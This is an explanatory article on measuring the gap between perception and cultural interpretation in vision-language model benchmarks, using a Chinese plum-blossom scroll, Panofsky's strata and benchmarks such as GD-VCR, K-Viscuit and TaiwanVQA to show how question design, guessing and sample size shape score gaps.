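# Measuring the gap between visual perception and cultural interpretation in vision-language models

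## Seeing an image and understanding what it means

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes in images and text and produces text. A user can ask it what a painting shows or what the painting means, and it will answer both questions fluently. To test these models on art, food, festivals and other cultural material, researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method) that score perception and interpretation separately. Perception covers the objects, colours, composition and written text visible in an image. Interpretation covers what the image means in a culture, such as its symbolism, its historical context or the aesthetic ideas behind it. Models tend to score lower on interpretation, and researchers often take the difference as proof that interpretation is a higher capability that the models lack.

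The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a model's interpretation of an image. A museum might use a model to draft wall labels, a teacher to explain a painting to a class, or an archive to describe heritage photographs. In each case, an accurate list of objects makes a wrong explanation easier to believe. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a five-layer benchmark of art criticism, warns of fake "expert" commentary that spreads misinformation in cultural education.

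### What is inside a vision-language model

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, describes three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A language model handles the text. A fusion mechanism lets the language model draw on the image vectors while it writes. The answer then comes out one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it:

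p(next token | image vectors, question, tokens so far)

Recent models mostly use the same version of this design, in which an encoder pretrained on images feeds a language model pretrained on text, according to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026).

A vision-language model's answer about a painting draws on two sources. The encoder provides evidence about the particular picture, while much of what the model can say about Confucian scholars or Mongol emperors comes from the text on which the language model was trained. A wrong explanation can start in the encoder, the language model or the link between them. Even a correct explanation can come almost entirely from the training text.

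### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

In a multiple-choice test, the model gets an image, a question and a short list of options, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Scoring takes no judgment, but the options carry information about the answer. With four options, random guessing scores about 25% on average, and a model can beat that by ruling out options that look implausible. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) reports that models given the image and the options but no question averaged 51.57% across six benchmarks and four model families, compared with 61.11% when the question was included.

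Free-text answering removes those cues. The model sees only the image and the question. As *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) points out, neither the order of the options nor their content can then help it. But someone has to decide whether "perseverance through hardship" matches a reference answer of "endurance", which a string comparison would mark wrong. Many benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades the answer against a reference answer, a rubric or a checklist.

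Whether a benchmark uses multiple-choice or free-text answers can change a model's score a lot. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the same questions about the same videos in both formats and had two model judges grade the free-text answers. On NExT-QA, the model scored 86.7% with options, but without them it scored 63.2% according to one judge and 54.0% according to the other. On EgoSchema, another of the six benchmarks, its score fell from 80.6% to 22.6% or 30.2%, depending on the judge. Part of that drop comes from the grading threshold. An answer counted as correct only if the judge rated it at least 80 out of 100, and the average rating on EgoSchema was about 58, so the typical answer was far from worthless. The questions are about video and don't involve culture, but image benchmarks use the same two formats and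 have the same problem.

### One painting at both levels

Yu and colleagues illustrate their layers with a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms. They don't name a particular work, so we can use a hanging scroll by Wang Mian (1287–1359), now in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, as an example.

At the perception level, a model should report rough branches with pale blossoms, name the flower as plum, and identify the technique as ink painting. The Met's *Fragrant Snow at Broken Bridge* gives the medium as ink on silk. The scroll also has four columns of writing, which Miami University's *Fragrant Snow at Broken Bridge* transcribes and translates. One line mentions a "Hermit of the Lonely Hill" who has remained true to himself. Copying out the characters is perception, and a model could do it perfectly without connecting the hermit to Lin Bu, a recluse who died in 1028.

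The interpretation level starts with why a painter would choose this plant. The plum flowers before all other trees, while the landscape is still bare. By Wang Mian's time, when China was under Mongol rule, the blossom had become what The Met describes as a symbol of purity and endurance in adversity. Wang Mian was himself an ambitious scholar, and Mongol rule had frustrated his prospects. The plum is also one of the "Four Gentlemen", along with the orchid, the chrysanthemum and the bamboo. Harvard Art Museums' *Cultivating Virtue* explains that each plant stands for a virtue of the ideal Confucian gentleman-scholar.

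The Minneapolis Institute of Art's *Four Gentlemen* dates the set's popularity among Chinese scholar painters to the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, nine years after Wang Mian died. Other accounts trace the grouping back to the Song dynasty, centuries earlier. A careful critic of this scroll might do better to say that Wang Mian's plums became the model for later painters of the subject, but a grader with "Four Gentlemen" on the checklist might mark that answer down.

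The aesthetic ideas come last, and here Yu and colleagues list *qiyun shengdong* ("spirit resonance") and *yijing* ("artistic conception"). *Qiyun shengdong* is the first of six principles for judging a painting that the critic Xie He wrote down around 550. It refers roughly to the vitality that passes from the painter into the work. Using the term well means connecting it to something painted on the silk, in this case perhaps the bold, calligraphic strokes of the branches.

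The two levels differ in how many answers they allow. The flower is a plum blossom, but it has several valid meanings. In announcing an exhibition on nature as symbol, The Met says that plum blossoms could represent "righteous bravery". The Met's *Wintry plum*, about a work in Wang Mian's manner, associates the plum with survival, rejuvenation and longevity, while the Minneapolis Institute of Art's *Plum Blossom* interprets the old tree as a symbol of the secluded scholar and his moral toughness. A judge whose reference answer is "resilience" has to decide how to score "longevity", but faces no similar decision when scoring the name of the flower.

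### Panofsky's three strata

The idea that pictures have layers of meaning, with the lower ones supporting the upper, is much older than the benchmarks. Yu and colleagues base their five layers on the work of the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who set out three strata in 1939 and later revised the text. The revised version, in *Meaning in the Visual Arts*, starts with an acquaintance lifting his hat in the street.

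When a gentleman lifts his hat, an observer strictly speaking sees only a change in a pattern of colours and lines. Identifying the man and his action already involves grasping a first kind of meaning, as does sensing whether he is in a good mood, and everyday experience is enough for both. Recognising the gesture as a greeting requires knowing the custom, which Panofsky traces to armed men who took off their helmets to show peaceful intentions. The gesture can also reveal something about the man's period, class, education and outlook, but only to an observer who combines it with many other observations.

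Panofsky carries the scheme over to art and lists, for each stratum, what the interpreter needs and what keeps the interpreter from going wrong.

| Act of interpretation | What it deals with | What the interpreter needs | What corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-iconographic description | Objects, events, expressive qualities | Practical experience | History of style: how periods depicted objects and events |
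| Iconographic analysis | Conventional themes, stories, allegories | Knowledge of literary sources | History of types: how periods depicted particular themes |
| Iconological interpretation | The underlying attitude of a person, period, class or religion | "Synthetic intuition" | History of cultural symptoms: how periods expressed their basic tendencies |

Leonardo's *Last Supper* can be read at three levels. At the first, it shows thirteen men around a dinner table. At the second, the men and the table represent the Last Supper. At the third, the work as a whole is a document of Leonardo's personality or of the Italian High Renaissance. Someone who did not know the Gospels would reach only the first level and see "an excited dinner party".

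Panofsky's strata are attractive to a benchmark designer because each depends on the one before it. He writes that a man with a knife may be St Bartholomew, but if the knife turns out to be a corkscrew, he is not. Iconographic analysis can be correct only if the objects are identified correctly, and iconological interpretation in turn requires correct iconographic analysis. Panofsky allows an exception at the second step for landscape, still life and scenes of everyday life, which may have no conventional subject to decode.

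Other parts of the essay fit a ladder less well. Even the plainest description requires some knowledge of history. In a painting by Rogier van der Weyden, a child hovers in the sky because the child is an apparition. In a manuscript miniature from around the year 1000, the city of Nain also appears in empty space, but it is not meant to be floating, because painters of that time did not treat blank background as real space. A viewer who doesn't know this could see the miniature clearly and still wrongly describe the city as floating.

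Technique is also hard to assign to a level. Yu and colleagues group the identification of medium and materials with visual perception, but for Panofsky a technical habit, such as Michelangelo's preference for stone over bronze, can be a symptom of the deepest level of meaning. The two views are compatible, since a viewer can name the ink without explaining why a scholar would choose it, but whoever designs the evaluation must partly decide where one level ends and the next begins. Panofsky himself warned that the neat categories in his table refer to aspects of one thing, and that in practice the three operations merge into "one organic and indivisible process".

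His prerequisites are also conditions for getting an interpretation right, not a theory of how abilities develop in a person, let alone in a model. A model given a caption that identifies an image as a Yuan dynasty plum painting can write "endurance in adversity" without having recognized anything in the image itself.

### Recognition and cultural understanding

Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the distinction in vision-language research in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, which introduced CulturalVQA, a benchmark of 2,378 free-text questions about images from 11 countries. Large collections of pictures from around the world already existed, including Dollar Street, with 38,479 photographs of household items, and a set of five million landmark images. Awal, Nayak and colleagues objected that these test recognition "as opposed to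 cultural understanding". Recognition means naming the object, person, place or practice in an image, and a model could name a stove or a temple without knowing what people do with it or why. For CulturalVQA, they had annotators write questions that someone from the same culture would find easy and an outsider would find hard.

In one error, GPT-4 named an object instead of its meaning. Asked what an ornament in a photograph is a sign of in Nigerian culture, it answered "Coral Beads", whereas the annotators answered royalty. In other errors, it failed to recognize what was shown, such as when it mistook a *naghali*, a traditional Iranian storyteller, for a dervish.

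CulturalVQA does not score failures of perception and interpretation separately. Many of its questions require a name (*rangoli*, *mandap*, *jebena*) and others require a meaning or a custom, but all of them count toward one accuracy figure, which was about 61% for GPT-4, the best model at the time. A model judge graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 73% to 79% of them. GPT-4 scored higher on rituals (about 63%) than on clothing (about 55%), so the less tangible aspects of culture were not always harder.

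### The score gap

A benchmark that does keep the levels apart yields two numbers, and the score gap is the first minus the second:

score gap = P − I

P is the perception-level score and I is the interpretation-level score, each as a percentage of the points available. A model that scores 90% on perception and 60% on interpretation has a gap of 30 percentage points. At least three things could cause a gap like this.

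The interpretation questions may simply be harder. They may have more than one defensible answer, as with the plum, more tempting wrong options, or a stricter judge. Many visitors to the Metropolitan Museum could name the flower but not say what it means, and few people would conclude that those visitors lack a capability.

The model may instead lack knowledge. If nothing in its training connected plum blossom with endurance, it will fail the question however well it sees, and it would also fail the same question asked in text alone. Panofsky's viewer, who sees the Last Supper as only a dinner party, has the same problem and would need to read the Gospels to understand the picture.

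The remaining possibility is a capability hierarchy, in which a model must perceive an image correctly to interpret it correctly. A model that mistakes the plum for a cherry will indeed tend to explain the wrong symbol. Yu and colleagues lean this way, taking the gap in their results to suggest that interpretation is "a qualitatively different capability tier" from visual perception. But dependence on perception cannot produce a gap on its own. Suppose the 90% and the 60% come from the same 100 pictures, with one question per level for each. Failed perception can account for at most 10 of the 40 failed interpretations. In the other 30 or more, the model described the picture correctly and still missed the meaning. The explanation for those failures must be a harder question, a missing fact, or some further ability that nobody has yet measured directly.

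## GD-VCR: simple and complex questions about the same film scenes

*Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to separate failures of perception from failures of cultural interpretation. It introduced GD-VCR (Geo-Diverse Visual Commonsense Reasoning), a benchmark of film and television scenes from four parts of the world. Models answered fewer questions correctly when the scenes were not Western. Either they had failed to recognise what was in the picture, or they had recognised it but lacked the knowledge to make sense of it. To find out which, Yin and colleagues wrote simple questions about pictures that already had complex ones and compared the scores.

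### Film scenes from four regions

GD-VCR follows the format of VCR, an older benchmark of four-option questions about film stills, most of them Western. Annotators took screenshots from films, series, documentaries and trailers from their own region. They were encouraged to choose occasions that are common everywhere but look different from place to place, such as weddings and funerals. Other annotators who knew the region's culture then wrote questions and correct answers in English. Answers could not depend on the plot. The writers also had to use common English expressions instead of local names, so a model has to work out what is going on but doesn't need to know, for example, what a garment is called. A question stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three checkers from the region approved it.

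A program chose the three wrong options from the correct answers to VCR's own questions, selecting ones that were relevant to the new question but unlike its correct answer. A model given only the text scored 35.33%, about ten points above chance, so the options contained slight clues to the correct answer. But the model scored between 33% and 37% in every region, so these clues can't explain much of the difference between regions.

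Yin and colleagues trained two models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, on VCR and then tested them. The models choose among the four options instead of writing their own answers.

| Region | Images | Questions | Human accuracy | VisualBERT | ViLBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 100 | 275 | 91.23% | 64.37% | 67.27% |
| South Asia | 87 | 221 | 92.98% | 54.90% | 63.57% |
| East Asia | 101 | 282 | 83.05% | 45.51% | 50.18% |
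| Africa | 40 | 108 | 87.93% | 47.53% | 59.73% |
| All | 328 | 886 | 88.84% | 53.95% | 59.99% |

The human scores come from crowd workers in the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered 40 randomly chosen questions per region. (The paper's text gives their score on East Asian images as 87.93%, but that is the African figure.) Although they were outsiders to three of the four regions, they beat both models in every region by about 24 points or more. They scored lowest on East Asia, 8 points below the West, compared with a 19-point drop for VisualBERT. With so few questions, the 8-point human difference could easily be chance.

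Outsiders did so well that most of the questions must be answerable from the scene plus general knowledge of how people behave, unlike CulturalVQA's questions, which were deliberately written to test insider knowledge. Awal and colleagues criticised GD-VCR for relying on film scenes, which leave out much of everyday life, and for its multiple-choice format.

### Adding simple questions

All 886 original questions are complex, or "high-order" in Yin and colleagues' terms. One asks why a guest looks so happy. The answer is that two other people in the picture are getting married, which a viewer has to infer from the wedding dress and the faces of the crowd. A simple, or "low-order", question, such as what a woman is wearing (a suit), requires only recognition.

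The GD-VCR study picked 30 images at random from each region and wrote simple questions about them, ending up with 22 questions for the West, 26 for East Asia, 16 for South Asia and 22 for Africa. It then compared VisualBERT's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the complex questions about the same images. The study used VisualBERT because its regional differences were larger than ViLBERT's.

| Region | Simple questions | Accuracy, simple | Behind the West, simple | Accuracy, complex | Behind the West, complex | Score gap (simple minus complex) |
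|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 22 | 65.15% | – | 66.60% | – | −1.45 |
| South Asia | 16 | 54.37% | 10.78 | 52.37% | 14.23 | 2.00 |
| East Asia | 26 | 58.74% | 6.41 | 50.47% | 16.13 | 8.27 |
| Africa | 22 | 56.06% | 9.09 | 40.35% | 26.25 | 15.71 |

VisualBERT did slightly better on the complex questions than on the simple ones for Western images. It did worse on the complex questions for the other regions, by 2.00 points for South Asia, 8.27 for East Asia and 15.71 for Africa. Yin and colleagues concluded that the model's ability to process basic visual information is more similar across regions, but that it cannot reason about complex situations in non-Western scenes.

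### Comparing the gap across regions

GD-VCR can be used to check whether a score gap comes only from harder questions. If VisualBERT did worse on complex questions simply because they were complex, the gap should also appear on Western images. It doesn't, so question type alone can't explain the 15.71-point gap on African images.

We can put a number on what is left by subtracting the Western gap from the African one:

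15.71 − (−1.45) = 17.16 points

The same subtraction gives 9.72 points for East Asia and 3.45 for South Asia. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It cancels out anything that makes one type of question harder by the same amount in every region. It also cancels out anything about a region's images that makes both types of question equally harder, such as darker or more crowded scenes.

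Regional differences in how hard the complex questions are don't cancel. Different people wrote these questions about different pictures. The African questions are slightly longer than the Western ones (8.0 words on average against 7.4), and the African questions and answers refer to more of the objects in each image (3.0 against 2.3). The human scores are somewhat reassuring, since British and American workers did only about 3 points worse on African questions than on Western ones. But they answered only the complex questions, so there is no human score gap between simple and complex questions to compare with VisualBERT's.

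A simple question also may not test the detail that the complex question depends on. In a traditional Chinese wedding scene, the clues are the bride's red clothes and the red cloth covering her face. A model could correctly identify a guest's suit, miss the cloth, and then fail to recognise the wedding. This would appear in the table as success at recognition and failure at reasoning, although the mistake was in recognition.

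### How much 22 questions can show

VisualBERT's scores are averages over three training runs. On the 22 simple African questions, 56.06% corresponds to 37 correct answers out of 66, and on the 22 simple Western questions, 65.15% corresponds to 43 out of 66. The nine-point difference is an average of two questions per run.

Three runs don't turn 22 questions into 66, because each run faced the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests regarding a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw of 22 would have produced a different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For a proportion p measured on n questions, it is

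standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5606 and n = 22, the standard error is 0.106, or 10.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 points, in each direction, so VisualBERT's accuracy on simple questions about African scenes could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 77%.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The Western score has a standard error of 10.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is 14.7 points, and the 95% interval is 9 ± 29 points. These data are compatible with VisualBERT recognising things in African scenes slightly better than in Western ones, or far worse.

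This formula is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that its intervals were too narrow on average. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which also gives sensible results when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. For 56% on 22 questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 36% to 74%, so the choice of formula hardly matters here, and the interval is wide because there are so few questions.

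The comparison of gaps is also inconclusive. The largest difference is 17 points, for Africa, but the simple questions alone contribute an uncertainty of 29 points either way. This assumes independent scores. Because the two types of question share pictures, the true interval may be somewhat narrower, but probably not by nearly enough to exclude zero. With similar scores, it would take roughly 120 questions of each type in each of the two regions for the interval around a 17-point difference to just exclude zero.

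The size of the gap also depends on which images are sampled. Africa has only 40 images in GD-VCR, and Yin and colleagues sampled 30 of them. VisualBERT scored 40.35% on the complex questions about the sampled images but 47.53% on all the African questions, so the sample was harder than the full set. If we compare the simple scores with the complex scores from the whole benchmark, the African gap shrinks from 15.7 to 8.5 points, and the East Asian gap grows from 8.3 to 13.2. That comparison is less fair because the images no longer match, but it changes which region has the largest gap.

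Retraining a model can also change its score on the African questions by several points. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) trained a similar model, VL-BERT, three times in *GD-COMET* and got 54.78%, 62.04% and 59.70%. The copy of VisualBERT in the benchmark's code repository, *GD-VCR*, scores 51.85% on these questions, about 4 points above the average in the paper.

### Which conclusions survive

The regional differences on the full benchmark are the best-supported findings. VisualBERT scores 19 points (±8) lower on East Asian scenes than on Western ones, and 17 points (±11) lower on African scenes. The South Asian deficit of 9 points (±9) is borderline. Its true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the benchmark has about 2.7 questions per image and questions about the same image are not fully independent. Yin and colleagues also call ViLBERT's deficits significant, but only the East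 Asian one (17 points, ±8) is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The deficit on complex questions in the African sample is also probably too large to be explained by sampling error alone. At the benchmark's average number of complex questions per image, 30 images would have about 80, which would give the 26-point deficit a margin of error of plus or minus 15 points.

Yin and colleagues also found evidence that culture is involved without relying on the simple questions, by grouping the images by occasion. VisualBERT scored 62% on Western weddings and 50% on weddings elsewhere. For images with customers, the scores were 67% and 44%. They suggest that customers in East and South Asian scenes often buy from street merchants, while Western customers shop in supermarkets. For parties, restaurants and students, which look more alike around the world, the differences were about 1 point or less.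 The pattern makes sense, but an occasion needed only ten images from a region to be included, so the individual figures are rough.

The results don't support the claim that the model recognises basic things about equally well everywhere. With so few questions, failing to find a large difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. In South Asia, VisualBERT's shortfall relative to the West was larger on simple questions (10.8 points) than on the benchmark as a whole (about 9.5 points).

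Larger tests of plain recognition do show regional differences. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) had several later models identify household objects in the Dollar Street photographs, and nearly all did better on the Western images than on the East Asian ones. Naming a toothbrush or a television takes no cultural interpretation. *GIVL* (2023), which presents a model trained to handle images from more of the world, reports 31.65% accuracy on Western and 26.15% on non-Western photographs from the same collection. So perception also varies by region, and we can't assume that all of the models' errors begin at interpretation.

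### Later models on the same questions

If VisualBERT struggled with non-Western scenes because it lacked cultural knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help most on those scenes. In a similar experiment, Bhatia and Shwartz trained a language model on 770,000 statements about different cultures and used it to generate inferences about each scene, such as that bowing in South Korea can be an apology. They then gave these inferences to a model based on VL-BERT, and its average accuracy rose from 58.63% to 63.51%. But accuracy rose by 4.7 points on Western scenes and 5.2 on East Asian ones, so the gap between them barely changed. Accuracy on African scenes rose by 6.6 points, but it can vary by about that much between training runs.

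*GIVL* narrowed the gap between Western and non-Western scenes. During training, the model had to judge whether a piece of knowledge matched an image, sometimes when the text described a different thing of the same general kind. It also had to detect when an object had been swapped for an unrelated lookalike, such as a red frisbee in place of a round Chinese paper cutting. Its best version scored 72.01% on GD-VCR, with non-Western scenes 4.97 points behind Western ones. The same gap for VisualBERT was about 15 points. (*GIVL* lists VisualBERT's gap as 10.42 because it compares Western scenes with the whole benchmark.) Since the training exercises link pictures to knowledge, we can't tell from the improvement whether recognition or knowledge had been the bottleneck.

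Newer models have long since replaced all of these. VisualBERT has about 135 million parameters, and its scores don't show how well a current model can interpret a wedding scene. The design is still useful because asking simple and complex questions about the same images, both from a region where the model does well and from regions where it does badly, can rule out the explanation that complex questions are just harder. This requires far more simple questions than Yin and colleagues wrote. Later benchmarks such as *CultureVLM* (2025), which covers more than 100 countries, test both recognition and cultural knowledge on a broader scale.

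## Multiple-choice benchmarks that pair recognition with cultural knowledge

Benchmarks written after GD-VCR have included both recognition and knowledge questions from the start, with hundreds or thousands of each. Sampling error is therefore a much smaller problem, but which kind of question is harder still varies between benchmarks.

### How K-Viscuit pairs its questions

Park, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation*, built K-Viscuit, a benchmark of Korean culture with 657 four-option questions about 237 photographs. Each photograph has one recognition question and one to four knowledge questions, for a total of 237 recognition questions and 420 knowledge questions. The text is in English, with romanised Korean words where English has no equivalent.

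Park and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, itself a vision-language model, to draft most of the questions. They gave it the photograph, the object's name, background information, some human-written examples, and separate instructions for each question type. Native Korean speakers then checked the drafts and rejected many that were factually correct but missed the cultural point, as well as knowledge questions that mainly tested recognition.

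The instructions for architecture happen to include an example of each type with the same answer, *ondol*, the traditional Korean underfloor heating:

- **Recognition:** "What is the name of the structure seen in the image?" The wrong options are *agungi* (the firebox), *jangdokdae* (a terrace for jars of sauce) and *buttumak* (the kitchen hearth).
- **Knowledge:** Which traditional Korean heated floor system goes with the heat source in the image? The wrong options are *daecheongmaru* (a wooden-floored hall), *anchae* (the inner quarters of a house) and *buttumak*.

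The first question requires a model to tell one part of a Korean house from another by sight. The second question contains a definition of *ondol*, and none of the wrong options is a heated floor, so anyone who knows the four words can answer it without the photograph. These are examples for GPT-4-Turbo to imitate, so they don't show how many of the final questions have the same weakness.

### Recognition was harder for most models

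Park and colleagues tested 13 models, and nine of them did worse on recognition than on knowledge. The table shows eight of the 13.

| Model | Recognition | Knowledge | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.21% | 59.76% | −9.55 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 55.27% | 64.29% | −9.02 |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.71% | 63.57% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.20% | 67.38% | 1.82 |
| Claude-3-opus | 69.62% | 70.24% | −0.62 |
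| GPT-4-Turbo | 78.90% | 81.90% | −3.00 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 83.97% | 80.24% | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 92.41% | 87.86% | 4.55 |

(The published table seems to have the knowledge scores of Claude-3-opus and Gemini-1.5-Pro the wrong way round. The overall scores of 70.02% and 81.58% only work out if the two are exchanged, as they are here.)

The margin of error on each gap is about 8 points for the weaker models and 4.6 for GPT-4o, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. But the seven weakest models all have negative gaps of 5 to 10 points, while the two strongest have positive ones. Park and colleagues suspect that recognising things from many cultures is inherently hard for these models.

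Another experiment tested whether poor recognition was lowering the knowledge scores. GPT-4o-mini answered the knowledge questions twice, the second time after seeing the recognition question for the same image and its answer. Its accuracy rose from 74.31% to 81.30%, which removes about a quarter of its errors. Correct answers rose from 25 to 33 out of 36 on heritage, but only from 20 to 21 out of 37 on games. This may be because knowing a monument's name is enough to recall its history, while knowing a game's name doesn't guarantee knowing its rules.

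### The gap on four other benchmarks

*TaiwanVQA*, by Hsieh, Liu and colleagues, contains 2,736 photographs of life in Taiwan and 5,472 questions in Traditional Chinese, with one recognition question and one reasoning question for each photograph. The test set has 1,000 of the photographs and their questions, and the rest are for training. One training photograph shows a graduation certificate from 1931. The recognition question is which degree it was for (Bachelor of Agriculture), which a model can read off the page. The reasoning question is which present-day school the issuing school corresponds to. To answer National Taiwan University, a model has to know what became of Taipei Imperial University. All 12 models scored higher on recognition than on reasoning, by 8 to 29 points.

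In *ChinaHeritaQA* (June 2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues report a gap in the same direction for World Heritage sites in China. Their benchmark has 14,133 five-option questions of seven types about 2,279 photographs from the social media platform Weibo. The models they tested averaged 87.46% when naming the site in a photograph and 84.37% when picking out the photograph of a named site. Even the best model scored only 64.42% when choosing the dynasty or period in which the buildings were built.

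*Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, October 2026) has 4,046 four-option questions about 499 heritage sites in the Philippines. It tests whether models can match photographs to names and, separately, whether they know facts about the sites, such as their location, history and official heritage status. Depending on the wrong options offered, models do either much better on recognition than on facts or about equally well on both.

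*CultureVLM* reports the opposite order. Its benchmark, CultureVerse, has 31,382 test questions about 11,085 cultural concepts from 188 countries and regions. The questions test recognition, cultural knowledge, or scene reasoning, which puts the concept into a short scenario. All 16 models scored higher on scene reasoning than on recognition. Knowledge questions were about as hard as recognition questions, with nine models scoring higher on knowledge and seven on recognition.

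GPT-4o took three of these tests:

| Benchmark | Recognition | The other question type | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaiwanVQA | 87.30% | 67.50% (reasoning) | 19.80 |
| K-Viscuit | 92.41% | 87.86% (knowledge) | 4.55 |
| CultureVerse | 84.67% | 90.86% (knowledge) | −6.19 |
| CultureVerse | 84.67% | 96.16% (scene reasoning) | −11.49 |

The tests differ in language, subject and scoring, and probably in the version of GPT-4o used. Still, a 31-point swing suggests that the gap does not measure a fixed shortfall in the model.

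### Wrong options that are easy or hard to reject

Tanawpamana provides the clearest evidence of how much the wrong options matter, because De Leon and colleagues wrote two versions of the naming questions. In the easy version, the wrong options come from other categories, so a church might appear alongside a bridge, a fort and a monument. In the hard version, they come from the same category, so a church appears alongside three other churches. Both versions use the same photographs, except that the hard version omits 18 sites in a miscellaneous category.

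All seven models scored between 90.0% and 99.2% on the easy version. On the hard version, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 6.3 points lower, and the other six scored between 25.6 and 31.5 points lower.

The choice between easy and hard recognition questions is enough to create or remove a score gap, even though the knowledge questions stay the same. GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 66.1% across the five kinds of knowledge question. No model scored below 90.0% on easy recognition, so GPT-5.4-Mini's gap is at least 23.9 points with the easy version. Only Gemini-3.5-Flash scored above 69.4% on hard recognition, so GPT-5.4-Mini's gap is at most 3.3 points with the hard version, and it may be negative.

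*ChinaHeritaQA* shows the same effect within single questions. In each question, one of the four wrong options is a site of the same type as the correct one, such as another set of Buddhist rock carvings. When models picked the wrong photograph, they chose that option 58% to 77% of the time, whereas random errors would give 25%.

The instructions for writing recognition questions often differ from those for knowledge questions. For recognition questions in K-Viscuit, Park and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to make the wrong options hard to distinguish from the answer, preferably with a similar colour, shape or texture. They describe similar options as a principle for the whole benchmark, but their published instructions for knowledge questions don't include it. In *CultureVLM*, GPT-4o wrote the questions, with instructions to make the wrong options challenging for recognition and "somewhat confusing"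 for knowledge. The instructions for scene reasoning have no such requirement, and scene reasoning was the easiest type.

TaiwanVQA doesn't fit this explanation. Its human writers had instructions to include misleading options in recognition questions but not in reasoning questions, and the recognition questions were still much easier. Lookalike options make a question harder, but other differences between the two question types can outweigh that effect.

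### Guessing

Easy options also raise the score of a model that doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, among the m options that it can't rule out. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m

If a model can answer 60% of each type of question and guesses on the rest, it will score 70% on recognition questions with four plausible options and 80% on knowledge questions with only two. The gap, recognition minus knowledge, is −10 points, even though the model does equally well on both without guessing.

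One set of CultureVerse questions about Peking opera includes a recognition question and a scene-reasoning question. The options for the recognition question are four kinds of Chinese opera. The scene-reasoning question is what a character's face paint and elaborate costume might symbolise. Two of its options, the weather in the story and the importance of technology, are absurd. The other two are the character's age and wisdom, and their social status and role, which is the correct answer.

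The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the reversed gap easier guessing could explain. If all four options are plausible, GPT-4o's recognition score of 84.67% corresponds to knowing about 80% of the answers. With the same knowledge and two plausible options, it would score about 90%. It scored 96.16% on scene reasoning, so easier guessing would explain around 5 of the 11.5 points, even if every scene-reasoning question were as easy to narrow down as the one about face paint.

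When m is the same for both types, guessing shrinks the gap. With four plausible options, a 20-point difference in the share of questions a model can answer without guessing becomes a 15-point difference in its score. The guessing rate can also vary within a benchmark. Blind guessing scores 25% on most of Tanawpamana's questions, but always answering "Luzon", the area with the most sites, scores 34.7% on the location questions.

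To limit guessing, Hsieh and colleagues ask each question four times, with the options in rotated positions, and give the model credit only if it is right every time. Four independent guesses would all be correct about 0.4% of the time. But a model that always prefers the same answer, wherever it appears in the list, will still get credit for about a quarter of the questions it can't answer. The method mainly catches models that favour a position, such as the first option. When Park and colleagues applied it to some of their models on K-Viscuit, accuracy fell by between 17% and 30% of its original value.

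### Hints in the text and questions answerable without the image

Knowledge questions are usually longer than recognition questions, which leaves more room for clues. In K-Viscuit, they average 15.5 words, compared with 10.1 for recognition questions. A knowledge question has to give context for the fact it tests, while a recognition question can be as short as "What dish is in the image?"

In the Peking opera example, the scene-reasoning question mentions a theatrical performance with vibrant costumes and symbolic gestures, which is enough to answer it without an image. *CultureVLM* attributes the high scores on scene reasoning to context that helps models connect what they see with its cultural meaning. The context may instead let them answer without using the image. Running the questions without images would distinguish between these explanations, but *CultureVLM* reports no such test.

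Hsieh and colleagues did run this test on five models:

| Model | Recognition, with image | Recognition, text only | Reasoning, with image | Reasoning, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-90B | 62.7% | 7.1% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 86.5% | 17.8% | 65.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.6% | 16.3% | 62.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 93.4% | 22.2% | 85.3% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 24.6% | 67.5% | 30.8% |

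Without the image, every model scored 6 to 11 points higher on reasoning than on recognition. These scores are not far from the 25% that a model would get by always choosing the same answer, so the clues in the text are probably modest, but they help more with reasoning.

The benchmark therefore probably understates the gap between recognition and reasoning. Suppose that GPT-4o, when shown the image, still correctly answers every question it got right from the text alone. Without those questions, it would score 83% on recognition and 53% on reasoning, and its gap would grow from 20 points to 30.

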